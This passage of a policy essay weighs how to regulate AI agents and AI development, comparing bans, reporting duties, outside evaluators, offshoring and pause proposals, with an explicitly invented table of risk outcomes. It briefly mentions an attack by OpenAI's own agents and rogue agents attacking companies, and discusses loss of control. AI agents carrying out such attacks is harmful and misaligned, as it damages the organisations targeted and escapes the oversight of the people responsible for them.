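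The companies are trying to shape the rules that come next. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's November essay goes further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles in it, including risk assessments, mandatory outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The essay also proposes that the government be able to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its sale. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI has also called for guardrails.

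These duties would fall on a few developers, whom regulators can find much more easily than an employee using an agent on a private phone. The duties would also cover research that no customer sees. But companies could still hand over as much work as they liked to any model that passed its tests, so the duties would do little about gradual disempowerment.

A law aimed at the users of agents would face the same problem as an employer's ban. It could forbid certain uses outright, or allow them on condition that users report them. Here are some invented outcomes, starting from the same 90 visible and 10 hidden tasks as before:

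| Law | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks | Risk if k = 1 | Risk if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 100 | 130 |
| Ban | 0 | 46 | 46 | 184 |
| Reporting duty that many users evade | 70 | 20 | 90 | 150 |
| Reporting duty that brings some hidden use into the open | 95 | 5 | 100 | 115 |

The ban cuts total use by more than half, but all the remaining use is hidden. It therefore gives the best result if hidden tasks are no more dangerous than visible ones, and the worst if they are four times as dangerous. A successful reporting duty reduces the danger from hidden tasks without reducing delegation, so it could lower the risk of loss of control without helping to preserve human influence over the economy.

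Whether a reporting duty works depends on what happens to people who comply. Employees and academics often concealed their AI use when disclosing it made others trust them less and nobody checked. If a bank lost customers because it had to report every agent, some of its staff would have a reason to leave agents out of the reports. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by letting firms report to a regulator in confidence, checking a sample of firms, and punishing concealment much more heavily than the use itself. However, confidential reports would not help customers choose a bank.

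Reporting also covers only incidents that somebody notices. Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, but OpenAI could not have reported the July attack before it knew that its own agents were responsible. Evaluators inside a company might notice sooner, but they would be less useful to the public if the company could remove most of their evidence from what they published, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

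Bans make more sense for uses where a single failure could be disastrous and inspectors know where to look. A country has few electricity grid operators, so a regulator could visit each one to check that no agent controls the switches. A general ban on agents that handle email would be almost impossible to enforce. On AI development, Lifland similarly prefers limits on the computing power companies spend on AI research to rules that block a model when its safety falls short, since nobody can yet judge a model's safety reliably. Lifland still thinks governments should have the power to block models, because otherwise we would have to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

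### When the work moves to another country

Restrictions in one country may move AI use to another with laxer rules. Much office work can move this way, though a hospital has to treat its patients where they live. Suppose American law stopped banks from using agents to investigate unmatched payments, and a bank hired a contractor abroad that used them. The bank's own records would show a fall in delegation, but its staff would not get the work back. Agents would still be doing it abroad, with access to the same payment data and out of reach of American inspectors.

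Nobody has shown that the restrictions of 2026 caused such a shift. The nearest precedent is German electricity, where net imports replaced almost a fifth of the lost nuclear output. A country could limit the problem by regulating the bank's payments wherever the work is done, making the bank responsible for its contractor's agents as well as its own. The contractor could still hide its use of agents, and the bank might prefer not to ask about it.

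Development could shift too, though existing data centres can't be moved quickly. The more immediate worry is that foreign laboratories would carry on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and proposed a verifiable arrangement among laboratories in several countries. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and rejects a complete halt partly for that reason. Lifland answers that America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown safety requires. On that view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, resuming slowly only if China refused.

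Slower adoption needs less agreement between countries than slower development does. A country whose banks restrict agents keeps some human control over its own payments even if other countries don't follow. It may have higher costs and slower growth as a result, and rogue agents from abroad can still attack a cautious company over the internet as easily as a careless one.
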